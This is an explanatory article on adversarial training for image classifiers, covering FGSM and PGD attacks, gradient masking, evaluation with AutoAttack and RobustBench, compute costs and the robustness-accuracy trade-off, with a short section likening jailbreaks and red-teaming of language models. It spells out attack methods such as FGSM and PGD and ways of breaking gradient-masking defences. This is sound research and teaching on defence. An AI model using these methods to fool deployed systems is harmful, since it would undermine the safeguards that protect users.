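# The cost of adversarial training and the search for cheaper defences

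## Adversarial examples and the training method meant to stop them, 2013 to 2018

Adversarial training is a method for making a machine-learning model harder to fool. During training, the developer attacks the model with inputs that contain small changes designed to cause mistakes, and teaches it the right answers for those inputs. Researchers first developed the method for image classifiers, neural networks that take a picture as a grid of numbers and return one label from a fixed list. Developers of language models adopted the idea later. Few other defences have survived determined attempts to break them, but adversarial training takes a lot of computation because the attack has to run again at every training step. The finished model also usually makes more mistakes on ordinary pictures than a model trained without it. Much research since 2018 has tried to reduce these drawbacks while keeping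 the same protection.

### The first adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a model get it wrong. The term comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took a picture that a network classified correctly, picked a wrong label, and searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would make the network give that label. For every network and every picture they tried, they found an altered version that a person could hardly tell from the original. They got AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, to label a series of unrelated pictures "ostrich" after altering them this way.

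Random noise does far less damage than deliberate changes. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the same researchers added so much noise that a person could hardly read the digits, yet about half were still classified correctly. Their deliberate changes were more than ten times smaller and reduced accuracy to zero, so the direction of a change matters much more than its size. They also found that many adversarial examples transfer between networks. A picture altered to fool one network often fools another with a different design or different training data, so an attacker can sometimes fool a network without having access to it.

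Szegedy and colleagues also mixed a constantly refreshed pool of adversarial examples into the training data for a small MNIST network. Its error on ordinary digits was below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% using a standard technique for preventing overfitting. They aimed to improve accuracy and gave little thought to security. The method required a lot of computation because each adversarial example needed its own optimisation run.

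Most later work set a limit on the change in advance instead of searching for the smallest change. A threat model states what an attacker may change and what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and a black-box attacker does not. In the most common threat model for images, the attacker may change every pixel, but none by more than a fixed amount called the perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon). A budget of 8/255 allows a shift of up to eight levels on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255. This threat model is popular largely because it is easy to state and to compute with, but it doesn't cover other changes a real attacker could make, such as rotating the picture or putting a sticker on the object.

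### One gradient step

With the budget fixed, the attacker's problem becomes: within these limits, make the network as wrong as possible. The loss, L(θ, x, y), is a number that measures how badly a network with weights θ does on picture x with true label y. Ordinary training computes how the loss changes with each weight and adjusts the weights to lower it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, computed how the loss changes with each pixel, and adjusted the pixels to raise it. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is a single line:

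```
x′ = x + ε · sign( ∇ₓ L(θ, x, y) )
```

The gradient, ∇ₓ L, is the list of slopes of the loss, one per pixel. FGSM keeps only the sign of each slope and moves every pixel by the full budget in the direction that increases the loss. The attack takes one forward pass and one backward pass through the network.

An attack on a classifier with two inputs can be worked out by hand. Suppose the classifier computes the score s = 3x₁ − 2x₂ − 0.5 and answers "A" when s is positive and "B" otherwise. The point (0.5, 0.4), whose true label is A, scores 1.5 − 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.2, so the classifier is right. The usual loss for a point of class A is log(1 + e⁻ˢ), which rises as s falls. Its gradient here is about −0.45 × (3, −2), or (−1.35, 0.90), and the signs are (−1, +1). With a budget of 0.1, FGSM adds 0.1 times these signs to the point, which moves it to (0.4, 0.5). The new score is 1.2 − 1.0 − 0.5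 = −0.3, and the classifier answers B.

The score fell by 0.1 × (3 + 2) = 0.5, which is the budget times the summed size of the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues explained adversarial examples by pointing out that this sum grows with the number of inputs, even when the change to each input stays just as small. CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 numbers per picture. In a linear classifier with that many weights of the same average size as in the example, shifting each input by less than 0.0001 would move the score by 0.5.

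In a linear model, FGSM finds the worst change the budget allows, but in a deep network it only approximates that change, because the slopes at x describe the loss accurately only near x. It still made a strong MNIST network misread 89.4% of the test digits, at a generous budget of a quarter of the brightness range.

FGSM also took little enough computation to use in training. Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the loss on each ordinary digit and the loss on its FGSM version, and recomputed the attacks as the weights changed. Error on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, and error on ordinary digits fell slightly, so the problem of computation seemed solved. Networks trained on random noise of the same size still misread 86% to 90% of the attacked digits.

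### Why one-step training failed

FGSM relies on slopes measured at the original picture. An attacker with a little more patience can take several small steps and measure the slopes afresh after each one. This is projected gradient descent (PGD):

```
xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign( ∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y) ) )
```

Here xᵗ is the altered picture after t steps, α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which brings the picture back inside the budget if a step takes it outside. For a per-pixel budget, the projection clips each pixel to the allowed range. With a step size of 2 and a budget of 8, a pixel that starts at its original value and moves in the same direction each time reaches the limit after four steps, and clipping keeps it there for the remaining steps. PGD-7 takes seven such steps and PGD-20 takes twenty. Attackers often start from a random point inside the budget and run the procedure more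 than once.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, applied one-step adversarial training to ImageNet, a collection of full-size photographs in a thousand classes. They used a close relative of FGSM that pushes each picture towards the label with the lowest predicted probability. The adversarially trained network scored 77.6% on ordinary photographs, against 78.4% for a normal one. Under the one-step attack at a budget of 8/255, it scored 74.5%, against 27.2% for the normal network. When they ran the same attack in many small steps, the scores fell to 3.0% and 1.8%, so the training gave almost no protection against the multi-step attack.

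*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) explained why training on FGSM examples can fail to make a network robust. A network can reach a low loss on these examples in two ways. It can become robust, so that no harmful change exists within the budget. Or its loss surface can become sharply curved around each training picture, so that the slopes there lead the one-step attack to a harmless change while harmful ones remain within the budget. Both outcomes score equally well in training, so the procedure does not favour robustness.

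Tramèr and colleagues found clear signs that the hardened ImageNet network's loss surface was curved in a way that weakened one-step attacks. They compared the directions of one-step and multi-step attacks on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The similarity was 0.13 for a normal network and only 0.02 for the hardened one. The error rates were stronger evidence. One-step attacks computed on the hardened network itself caused 26.6% errors, while those transferred from an undefended network caused 36.3%, even though an attacker who knows the weights should never do worse than one who doesn't. Tramèr and colleagues proposed training on attacks prepared against other networks, whose slopes the model in training cannot influence. This helped against transferred attacks, but a white-box PGD attacker could still defeat it.

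Whether FGSM training fails depends on the perturbation budget, ε. When ε is small, the loss is often close to linear over the permitted region, and FGSM finds much the same examples as PGD. At the larger budgets that became standard, plain FGSM training failed, though researchers later found ways to fix it.

### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into one formula:

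```
min over θ of  E(x,y) [ max over δ in S of  L(θ, x + δ, y) ]
```

S is the set of permitted changes, such as all those within 8/255 per pixel, and E(x,y) is the average over pictures and their labels. In the inner part, the attacker looks for the change δ that makes the loss as large as possible. In the outer part, the developer looks for weights that keep this worst-case loss low. If the worst-case loss is small for some picture, no permitted change to that picture can fool the network. FGSM training also fits the formula, but it solves the inner problem only very roughly. On this view, the way to fix its failure is to solve the inner problem better.

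In each training iteration on CIFAR-10, the program draws a batch of labelled pictures and shifts each one to a random point within the budget. It then runs seven PGD steps on the pixels while holding the weights fixed. Next it feeds the attacked pictures through the network, computes the loss against the true labels, and adjusts the weights to lower that loss, as in ordinary training. It then discards the attacked pictures because they were made for the old weights. Each PGD step needs its own forward and backward pass through the network, and these passes account for most of the method's computation.

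It was unclear whether PGD would work, because the loss of a deep network is an irregular function of the pixels. PGD might have stopped at a low local peak and missed a much more harmful change nearby. Mądry and colleagues tested this by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around individual pictures. The runs ended in many different places, but the loss at those places was nearly the same, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that a network robust to PGD would be robust to any attack that relies on gradients. Their evidence was experimental, and they acknowledged that isolated points with higher loss might exist.

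Kurakin and colleagues had also tried multi-step attacks in training, but saw no benefit and guessed that much larger models might be needed. The experiments of Mądry and colleagues support that guess. Their smallest networks worked fine with ordinary training, but when trained against PGD they returned the same class for every picture. Robustness needs a more complicated boundary between the classes than a small network can represent. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues therefore made a standard network ten times wider.

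This network classified 87.3% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly, compared with 95.2% for a normally trained network of the same design. At an attack budget of 8/255, its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD-7 and 45.8% under PGD-20. The corresponding MNIST network was 89.3% accurate under the strongest attack tested. Mądry and colleagues called the CIFAR-10 result significant but "still far from satisfactory", which seems fair because barely visible changes could still make the network misclassify more than half of the pictures.

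### Gradient masking and the defences that broke

The FGSM-trained networks exhibited gradient masking, in which a defence disrupts the gradients that an attack follows but doesn't remove the adversarial examples. Such a defence looks strong in tests until someone finds those examples another way.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, published in early 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. These were all the accepted defences whose inventors claimed, without a mathematical proof, that they could withstand a white-box attacker. Seven relied on masked gradients. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partly, each under the threat model its inventors had chosen.

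The attack by Athalye and colleagues on thermometer encoding is an example. This defence replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros that fills up like a thermometer. The encoding changes in jumps, so it has no usable slope, and attacks that need slopes fail. Athalye and colleagues ran the network normally in the forward direction, but replaced the jumps with a smooth ramp when they computed the slopes. Their attack reduced the encoding's accuracy from a reported 50% to 0%. A version that combined the encoding with adversarial training fell from a reported 80% to 30%. That is well below what PGD training achieves without the encoding, probably because the combined version was trained against too weak an attack.

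For defences that randomly alter the picture before classifying it, they averaged the slopes over many random alterations so that the attack worked against a typical one.

The two defences that withstood attack were both forms of adversarial training. The PGD training of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of roughly 8/255. A variant that trains partly on attacks prepared against an earlier network kept 15% against perturbations about half that size. These results don't prove either defence secure, because a single working attack is enough to break a defence and no number of failed attacks can show that none exists.

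Athalye and colleagues also listed warning signs of masking: a one-step attack does better than a multi-step one, a black-box attack does better than a white-box one (as in the ImageNet network above), or an attack with no limit on the change still fails on some pictures. Above all, they asked anyone proposing a defence to test it against adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of how it works.

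### How researchers measure robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every change the threat model permits. Nobody can compute this exactly for networks of useful size, so researchers estimate it by running an attack and measuring the share of inputs the model still classifies correctly. This estimate is an upper bound, since a better attack might lower it, and it means little without the name of the attack and the budget.

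Inventors tended to pick attacks that their own defences survived. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduced AutoAttack, a fixed test with nothing for the tester to tune. It combines four attacks, two of which are versions of PGD that set their step sizes automatically. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that moves a picture across the boundary between two classes. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search instead of gradients, so masked gradients do not stop it. A picture counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds.

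One of the two PGD versions also uses a different loss, because the usual one can cause masking by accident. Multiplying all of a network's output scores by a large constant leaves every decision the same, but it makes the network so confident that the slopes of the usual loss round to zero in the computer. PGD then has no slope to follow, and the network looks robust. Croce and Hein found one published model in nearly this state, and dividing its scores by a constant made the attack work much better. Their replacement loss does not change when the scores are rescaled.

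They ran AutoAttack on 49 published models whose output involves no randomness. Robust accuracy was lower than originally reported for 48 of them, and more than ten percentage points lower for 13. One CIFAR-10 defence dropped from a claimed 66.9% to 26.9%. The public model from Mądry and colleagues had 87.1% clean accuracy and 44.0% robust accuracy, the latter within two points of the PGD-20 figure from three years earlier.

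RobustBench, a public leaderboard introduced by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), applies AutoAttack to every entry at a fixed perturbation budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 for ImageNet. *VanillaBench* (2026) describes it as the most widely used standardised benchmark in the field. To keep comparisons reliable, RobustBench excludes classifiers that have zero gradients, behave randomly, or run an optimisation procedure on each input before answering. Croce and colleagues concede that this may bias the leaderboard. The exclusions matter to anyone looking for a defence that needs less computation, because many alternatives to retraining work in one of these ways and so have no standard score to compare with adversarial training. Testing them requires adaptive attacks designed for each defence, which takes skill and time.

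AutoAttack can overestimate robustness even for entries that meet the rules. One model had a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack measured 18.5%, and Croce and colleagues lowered that to 7.4% just by restarting Square Attack thirty times. The tool now prints a warning when its random search beats its gradient attacks by more than a small margin.

### The same ideas for language models

For language models, the counterpart of an adversarial example is a jailbreak, a prompt that makes a model give an answer it was trained to refuse, such as instructions for building a weapon. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave in order to find its faults, either by hand or with automated programs. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the forbidden behaviour, so lower is better, whereas higher is better for robust accuracy. Over-refusal, the refusal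 of harmless requests, corresponds to lost clean accuracy. The attack success rate and the over-refusal rate should be reported together, because a developer could reduce the first to zero by making the model refuse everything. The perturbation budget has no close equivalent. A jailbreak may be a short string of odd characters or several pages of role-play, and no accepted limit like 8/255 defines which prompts a defence has to withstand.

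## What adversarial training costs in computation

The computation needed for PGD training depends mainly on K, the number of attack steps, because each step takes almost as much work as an ordinary training update.

### Counting the passes

An ordinary update takes one forward pass, in which the network computes its answers and the loss, and one backward pass, which gives the slope of the loss for every weight. A PGD step also takes one forward and one backward pass, but it needs the slopes for the pixels. Adversarial training runs K of these steps before each update, so it makes K + 1 pairs of passes where ordinary training makes one. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues give K + 1 as the rough multiplier in *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019). *SORA* (2026) uses the same count, with 11 forward and 11 backward passes per batch for PGD-10 and one of each for ordinary training.

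The K + 1 rule overestimates the computation needed because it treats all passes as equal. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) counted floating-point operations (FLOPs), the single additions and multiplications in a training run. They found that an update with ten attack steps takes 9 times as much computation as an ordinary update, rather than the 11 times the rule predicts. An ordinary backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, because at each layer it computes slopes for the weights and also slopes to pass down to the layer below. The attack holds the weights fixed and needs only the second calculation, so its backward pass takes about as much computation as a forward pass.

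Bartoldson and colleagues trained with TRADES, a variant whose loss also compares the network's output on the attacked picture with its output on the original. This adds a few passes. In units of one forward pass, their count for one update is:

```
10 attack steps, each 1 forward + 1 pixel-only backward    20
1 forward pass on the original pictures, for the attack     1
2 forward passes, to compute the training loss              2
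1 backward pass covering both sets of pictures              4

total  27
```

An ordinary update takes 1 + 2 = 3 units, so 27 units is 9 times as many. Without the TRADES extras, the same reasoning gives 2K + 3 units for K steps, or (2K + 3) / 3 times as many as an ordinary update. That is about 7.7 times for PGD-10 and 5.7 times for PGD-7, compared with 11 and 8 under the K + 1 rule.

Buying more processors only partly helps. Several processors can share the pictures in a batch, but the steps for each picture have to run in sequence because each step starts from the change the previous one produced, as *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) points out.

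### Measured training times

Shafahi and colleagues reported that a Wide ResNet (a common type of image classifier) took 780 minutes (13 hours) to train on CIFAR-10 with ordinary training and 5,418 minutes (just over 90 hours) with PGD-7. The ratio is 6.9, which falls between the two counts. In *Improving the affordability of robustness training for DNNs*, Gupta, Dube and Verma (2020) timed both kinds of training on the same pair of GPUs (graphics processors), with the same settings and number of epochs (passes through the training set). *Ignition Phase* (2025) gives times for a single epoch with a 20-step attack.

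| Source | Network and data | Attack steps | Ordinary | Adversarial | Measured ratio | K + 1 | (2K + 3) / 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shafahi and colleagues | Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 2 | 811 min | 2,053 min | 2.5 | 3 | 2.3 |
| Shafahi and colleagues | Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 7 | 811 min | 5,157 min | 6.4 | 8 | 5.7 |
| Shafahi and colleagues | Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 7 | 780 min | 5,418 min | 6.9 | 8 | 5.7 |
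| Gupta and colleagues | Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 2.2 h | 14.7 h | 6.7 | 11 | 7.7 |
| Gupta and colleagues | ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 1.1 h | 6.8 h | 6.2 | 11 | 7.7 |
| *Ignition Phase* | ResNet-50 | 20 | 19.25 s | 123.85 s | 6.4 | 21 | 14.3 |

The K + 1 rule overestimates the ratio in every row, and by the last row it is three times too high. This is probably partly because an epoch includes work that the attack doesn't repeat, such as loading the images and updating the weights. On a fast GPU with small images, this work can take up much of an ordinary epoch, which lowers the ratio.

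The ratio also depends on how many GPUs are used. In *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), PGD-7 training took roughly six times as long as ordinary training when both used two GPUs, but only about twice as long when both used eight. This is probably because GPUs have to exchange results at every weight update but not during the attack, so ordinary training speeds up less when GPUs are added.

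Newer hardware has cut training times, but adversarial training still takes several times as long as ordinary training. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) reports 3.25 minutes for ordinary training of a small network on CIFAR-10 and 18.73 minutes for PGD training, a ratio of 5.8. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, the times were about 65 and 230 minutes, a ratio of 3.6.

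### The first ImageNet runs

ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, compared with 50,000 in CIFAR-10, and its images are much larger. When Athalye and colleagues reviewed defences in early 2018, nobody had shown that PGD training worked at that scale.

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, ran adversarial training at Google Brain on 53 machines, each with one Nvidia P100 GPU. Fifty machines computed the weight updates and three were backups. Training took about six days, or some 7,600 GPU-hours. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, used 128 of Nvidia's newer V100 GPUs at Facebook and a 30-step attack. Training took 38 hours for their ResNet-101 and 52 hours for their larger ResNet-152, or about 4,900 and 6,700 GPU-hours. *Instance adaptive adversarial training* (2019) reports 94 hours on 128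 V100s for a ResNet-152, or about 12,000 GPU-hours.

Both 2018 teams trained on targeted attacks, which push a picture towards a particular wrong class. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer. Kannan and colleagues preferred targeted attacks because ImageNet contains many near-identical classes, and they didn't consider it meaningful to make a model mistake one breed of dog for a very similar one. But a real attacker may accept any mistake, and reaching the nearest wrong class is usually much easier than reaching one picked at random from a thousand. A targeted step needs the same passes as an untargeted one, so these teams used as much computation as untargeted training would have needed, but trained against a weaker attacker.

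### Costs outside the multiplier

The ratios above compare two ways of training the same network for the same number of epochs, so they leave out the extra computation when a developer uses a larger network and more epochs to make a model robust, as developers usually do. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks couldn't learn from PGD attacks, and later researchers used much larger ones. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, tested Wide ResNets that ranged from 10.5 to 77.6 billion FLOPs per forward pass, a factor of 7.4, and compared training for 100 epochs with training for 400. Moving from the smallest network and the short schedule to the largest network and the long one multiplies the computation by about 30.

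The attack adds little to memory use, since the program can discard the intermediate results of one step before it begins the next. *Learning Provably Robust Estimators for Inverse Problems via Jittering* (2023) reports similar GPU memory use for ordinary and adversarial training of networks that remove noise from pictures. The extra memory comes from what developers add to improve robustness. Debenedetti and colleagues report that keeping a running average of the weights doubles memory use, and that GELU, a smoother replacement for the usual function between layers, raises it to 1.5 times. Larger networks also need more memory.

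Finding good settings for adversarial training takes many runs. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) found that a slightly different weight decay, a setting that keeps the weights small, could lower robust accuracy by more than seven percentage points. They also found that published methods used inconsistent basic settings, and that these differences could outweigh the methods' claimed improvements. A researcher who skips the search can therefore mistake the effect of a setting for that of a better defence.

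For *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), a thorough search of training settings, Gowal, Qin and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 150 robust models. They trained two for each setting because results vary more from run to run than in ordinary training. Each run used 32 cores of Google's TPU chips and took about an hour and a half with the smallest network. Even if every model had been that small, the total would have been around 7,200 core-hours.

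Measuring robustness also takes a lot of computation, because every test is an attack, whereas measuring ordinary accuracy takes one forward pass per image. Gowal and colleagues ran PGD-40 on 1,024 held-out images throughout training to select the best version of each model. For the final test, they ran two attacks of 100 steps with five restarts each, then a third of 200 steps with ten restarts. An image that survives all three attacks has been through 3,000 steps. If half of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images survive, those images alone need 15 million attack steps, the same number as 30 epochs of PGD-10 training.

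### A worked budget

Gupta and colleagues used the same hardware and settings for both kinds of training, so their timings make a convenient base for a budget. Their Wide ResNet took 2.2 hours on two V100s with ordinary training (4.4 GPU-hours) and 14.7 hours with PGD-10 (29.4 GPU-hours). Google Cloud's *GPU pricing* lists the V100 at $2.48 an hour.

Suppose a researcher tries 20 settings and trains two models for each, as Gowal and colleagues did, then repeats the search with the largest network that Debenedetti and colleagues tested. Suppose also that training time grows in proportion to FLOPs.

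| Project | Ordinary training | PGD-10 training |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 4.4 GPU-hours, $11 | 29.4 GPU-hours, $73 |
| 40 runs | 176 GPU-hours, $436 | 1,176 GPU-hours, $2,916 |
| 40 runs, largest network | about 1,300 GPU-hours, $3,200 | about 8,700 GPU-hours, $21,600 |

These sums cover only the GPUs and exclude robust evaluation. A university group could easily afford a single small run. The cost becomes serious when the network is large and the researcher needs dozens of runs to learn anything useful.

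At the same list prices, one ImageNet run by Xie and colleagues with the ResNet-152 would cost about $16,500. The run by Kannan and colleagues would cost about $11,100, at $1.46 an hour for a P100. These figures exclude failed attempts and are not what the companies paid.

GPU prices can also rise. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* reported that the cloud company Nebius was raising its price for an H100, a much faster GPU than the V100, from $3.85 to $4.50 an hour on 1 October 2026. At the new price, nineteen minutes on one H100, about the length of the 2026 CIFAR-10 run above, would still cost only about $1.40.

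### Who could not afford it

In 2019, Shafahi and colleagues wrote that only laboratories with hundreds of GPUs had been able to do adversarial training on ImageNet. That is a slight exaggeration, since Kannan and colleagues used 53, but few universities could have reserved even that many for a week. Most academic researchers worked on CIFAR-10 or MNIST instead, so they could not easily check whether their ideas also worked on full-size photographs.

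Even on CIFAR-10, adversarial training limited how many experiments researchers could run. At the speeds Shafahi and colleagues reported, a researcher with one GPU could finish 51 ordinary training runs in four weeks, but only seven with PGD-7. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) wrote in *Fast is better than free* that the extra computation had slowed research on robustness because researchers couldn't easily scale up to much larger networks or quickly train a model to test a new idea. Both teams were introducing faster methods, so they had some reason to stress the problem, but the timings support them.

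Faster training methods have since greatly reduced the computation needed for small experiments, but the strongest results still tend to come from organisations with a lot of hardware. Debenedetti and colleagues observed in 2023 that the best-performing robust models were often very large ones trained by industrial laboratories. Their own study of what drives robustness used 320 models and more than ten thousand GPU-hours, all on CIFAR-10.

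## How much robustness it gives and how much accuracy it takes

An ordinary CIFAR-10 network misclassifies every attacked picture. Adversarial training lets it classify nearly half of them correctly, but more than doubles its mistakes on unaltered pictures.

### Matched comparisons

Shafahi and colleagues measured the gain in robustness and the loss of accuracy on Wide ResNets, using the PGD-20 attack. For CIFAR-10, they used the public PGD-trained network from Mądry and colleagues. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) made the same comparison with a ten-step attack on more datasets, including SVHN (photographed house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (a subset of the ImageNet classes). Each cell below gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy.

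| Source | Data | Budget | Ordinary training | PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shafahi and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 95.01%, 0.00% | 87.25%, 45.84% |
| Shafahi and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 78.84%, 0.00% | 59.87%, 22.76% |
| Yang and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.81%, 0.00% | 83.51%, 43.51% |
| Yang and colleagues | SVHN | 8/255 | 95.85%, 2.66% | 91.68%, 54.17% |
| Yang and colleagues | Restricted ImageNet | about 1/255 | 93.47%, 7.89% | 90.33%, 82.25% |
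| Yang and colleagues | MNIST, small network | about 25/255 | 99.20%, 59.83% | 99.31%, 97.21% |

The loss of clean accuracy ranges from nothing on handwritten digits to 19 percentage points on CIFAR-100, where the network has to distinguish a hundred classes. Training against a stronger attack also increases the loss. On CIFAR-100, Shafahi and colleagues got 67.94% clean and 17.08% robust accuracy by training with two-step PGD. Going from two steps to seven added less than six points of robust accuracy and reduced clean accuracy by eight points.

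Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose an attacker alters a share q of the inputs, and every mistake does equal harm. On Shafahi and colleagues' CIFAR-10 figures, the PGD-trained network loses 7.76 points on the unaltered inputs and gains 45.84 points on the altered ones. The two networks make equally many mistakes when

```
7.76 × (1 − q) = 45.84 × q
```

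which gives q = 14.5%. The same sum gives about 45% for CIFAR-100 and 4% for Restricted ImageNet. Few classifiers face attacks that often, although one successful attack may do more harm than many ordinary mistakes. Yang and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which will mostly meet regular street signs and rarely an adversarial one. They expect that a designer who has to give up accuracy might choose to forgo robustness altogether.

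The loss in accuracy has shrunk since then. The record for CIFAR-10 is now 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy, but reaching it took far more data and computation.

### An argument that some loss is unavoidable

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that part of the accuracy loss may remain however much data a developer has. They proved this for an artificial task with two equally common labels, +1 and −1. Each input has one reliable feature, which equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. It also has many weak features, which are random numbers with a standard deviation of 1 and an average shifted slightly towards the label.

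Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each with a tilt of 0.03. One weak feature predicts the label 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so the tilt is three standard deviations, and the sign of the average matches the label 99.9% of the time. A classifier trained to maximize clean accuracy will therefore rely on the weak features.

An attacker who may change each feature by 0.06 can turn every tilt from +0.03 to −0.03. The average then has the right sign only 0.1% of the time. The reliable feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 cannot flip its sign, and a classifier that uses only this feature scores 95% with or without the attack.

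Even a cleverer classifier cannot get both high clean accuracy and high robust accuracy here. Suppose its clean accuracy is 99%. The reliable feature is misleading on 5% of inputs, so even if all the classifier's mistakes fall on those inputs, it gets only a fifth of them wrong and follows the weak features on the rest. Now suppose an attacker picks an input whose reliable feature is correct and reverses the weak ones. The result looks exactly like an input from the other class with a misleading reliable feature, so the classifier follows the weak features at least four times in five and gets the answer wrong. Inputs with a correct reliable feature make up 95% of the total, and the classifier is right on at most a fifth of them under this attack, so its robust accuracy is at most 19%.

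If the reliable feature is right with probability p, a classifier with clean accuracy of 1 − δ can have robust accuracy of at most δ × p / (1 − p). With p at 95%, a classifier with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76% robust accuracy. More data cannot raise this limit, because the limit applies even when the probabilities are known exactly.

The theorem shows that such tasks can exist, but not whether classifying photographs is one of them. Tsipras and colleagues found some resemblance to these tasks when they trained linear classifiers on MNIST. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels that were only weakly correlated with the label, while adversarial training gave no weight to pixels whose correlation fell below a threshold.

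### Replies from separated classes and limited data

Yang and colleagues replied that real image classes don't overlap in the way the artificial task requires. For each picture in four datasets, they found the nearest picture of a different class, measuring distance by the largest difference in any single pixel value. On CIFAR-10, the closest pair in the training set was 0.212 apart on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. An attacker who can change each pixel by at most 0.031 can't make those two pictures match, even by altering both. The classes in the other three datasets were also far enough apart, after a handful of duplicated or very noisy pictures were set aside.

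They then proved that a perfect robust classifier exists whenever the classes are far enough apart. Suppose every picture of one class is at least 2r from every picture of any other class, and the classifier picks whichever class is nearest. A picture is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from the others. After a change smaller than r, it is still less than r from its own class and more than r from the others, so the classifier still labels it correctly.

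This reply is weaker than it looks, because the distances were measured on a finite sample. Consider 50,000 inputs drawn from the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues, with the numbers used above. Any two inputs are almost certain to differ a lot in at least one of the 10,000 random features, so the closest pair from opposite classes would be more than 4 apart, while the attacker's budget is only 0.06. The sample would pass the separation test, yet the theorem guarantees a trade-off. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not establish perfect robustness for the whole distribution. Their nearest-class rule also requires knowing every possible picture of each class, which no training set provides. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) adds that a robust classifier may exist even if a learner cannot find it from the data.

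Their experiments are more persuasive. The PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network in the table above had about 93% robust accuracy on its training pictures and 43.51% on the test pictures. A network of that size can evidently fit the attacked pictures, but it generalizes poorly to new ones. Yang and colleagues tried dropout, a standard remedy that switches off random parts of the network during training. On SVHN, dropout raised the clean accuracy of a TRADES-trained network from 91.85% to 94.10% and its robust accuracy from 54.37% to 62.41%. On CIFAR-10, it raised the clean accuracy of PGD training by 1.7 points but slightly lowered robust accuracy.

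Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, attributed the tradeoff to limited data. On CIFAR-10, they found that the gap in clean accuracy between ordinary and adversarial training narrows as the number of labelled images grows. They also explained how adding examples can make a model worse even when their labels are correct.

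In one example, a linear model has true weights of 1 and 0 on two features. The training data give no information about either weight, so a method that favours small weights sets both to 0. Suppose one correct training example is then added in which both features equal 1, so the answer is 1. This shows only that the weights sum to 1, and the smallest weights that fit are 0.5 and 0.5. The first weight is now closer to its true value, but the second, which was correct, is now wrong. If the second feature varies much more than the first in real inputs, the new error outweighs the improvement. With variances of 1 and 10, the average squared error rises from 1 to 2.75. Enough further examples would determine both weights and remove the harm.

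Adversarial training also adds correct examples around each training picture, and these may lower clean accuracy in the same way. To counter this, Raghunathan and colleagues had an ordinary network label 500,000 extra pictures, then trained adversarially on all the pictures. The extra pictures raised clean accuracy from 87.3% to 91.8%, and robust accuracy under PGD-20 from 45.8% to 58.5%. An ordinary network trained without them had 95.2% clean accuracy, so the gap in clean accuracy roughly halved.

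Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when they had few training images, especially on MNIST, and began to reduce it only as the training set grew. This seems to contradict the finding that more data narrows the gap in clean accuracy between standard and adversarial training, but both can hold if the gap first widens and then narrows. Raghunathan and colleagues cite a theoretical study by Min and colleagues that predicts this pattern for small perturbations, though Min and colleagues tested it only in simulations. For larger perturbations, which can change the right answer, the same theory predicts a loss of accuracy that no amount of data removes.

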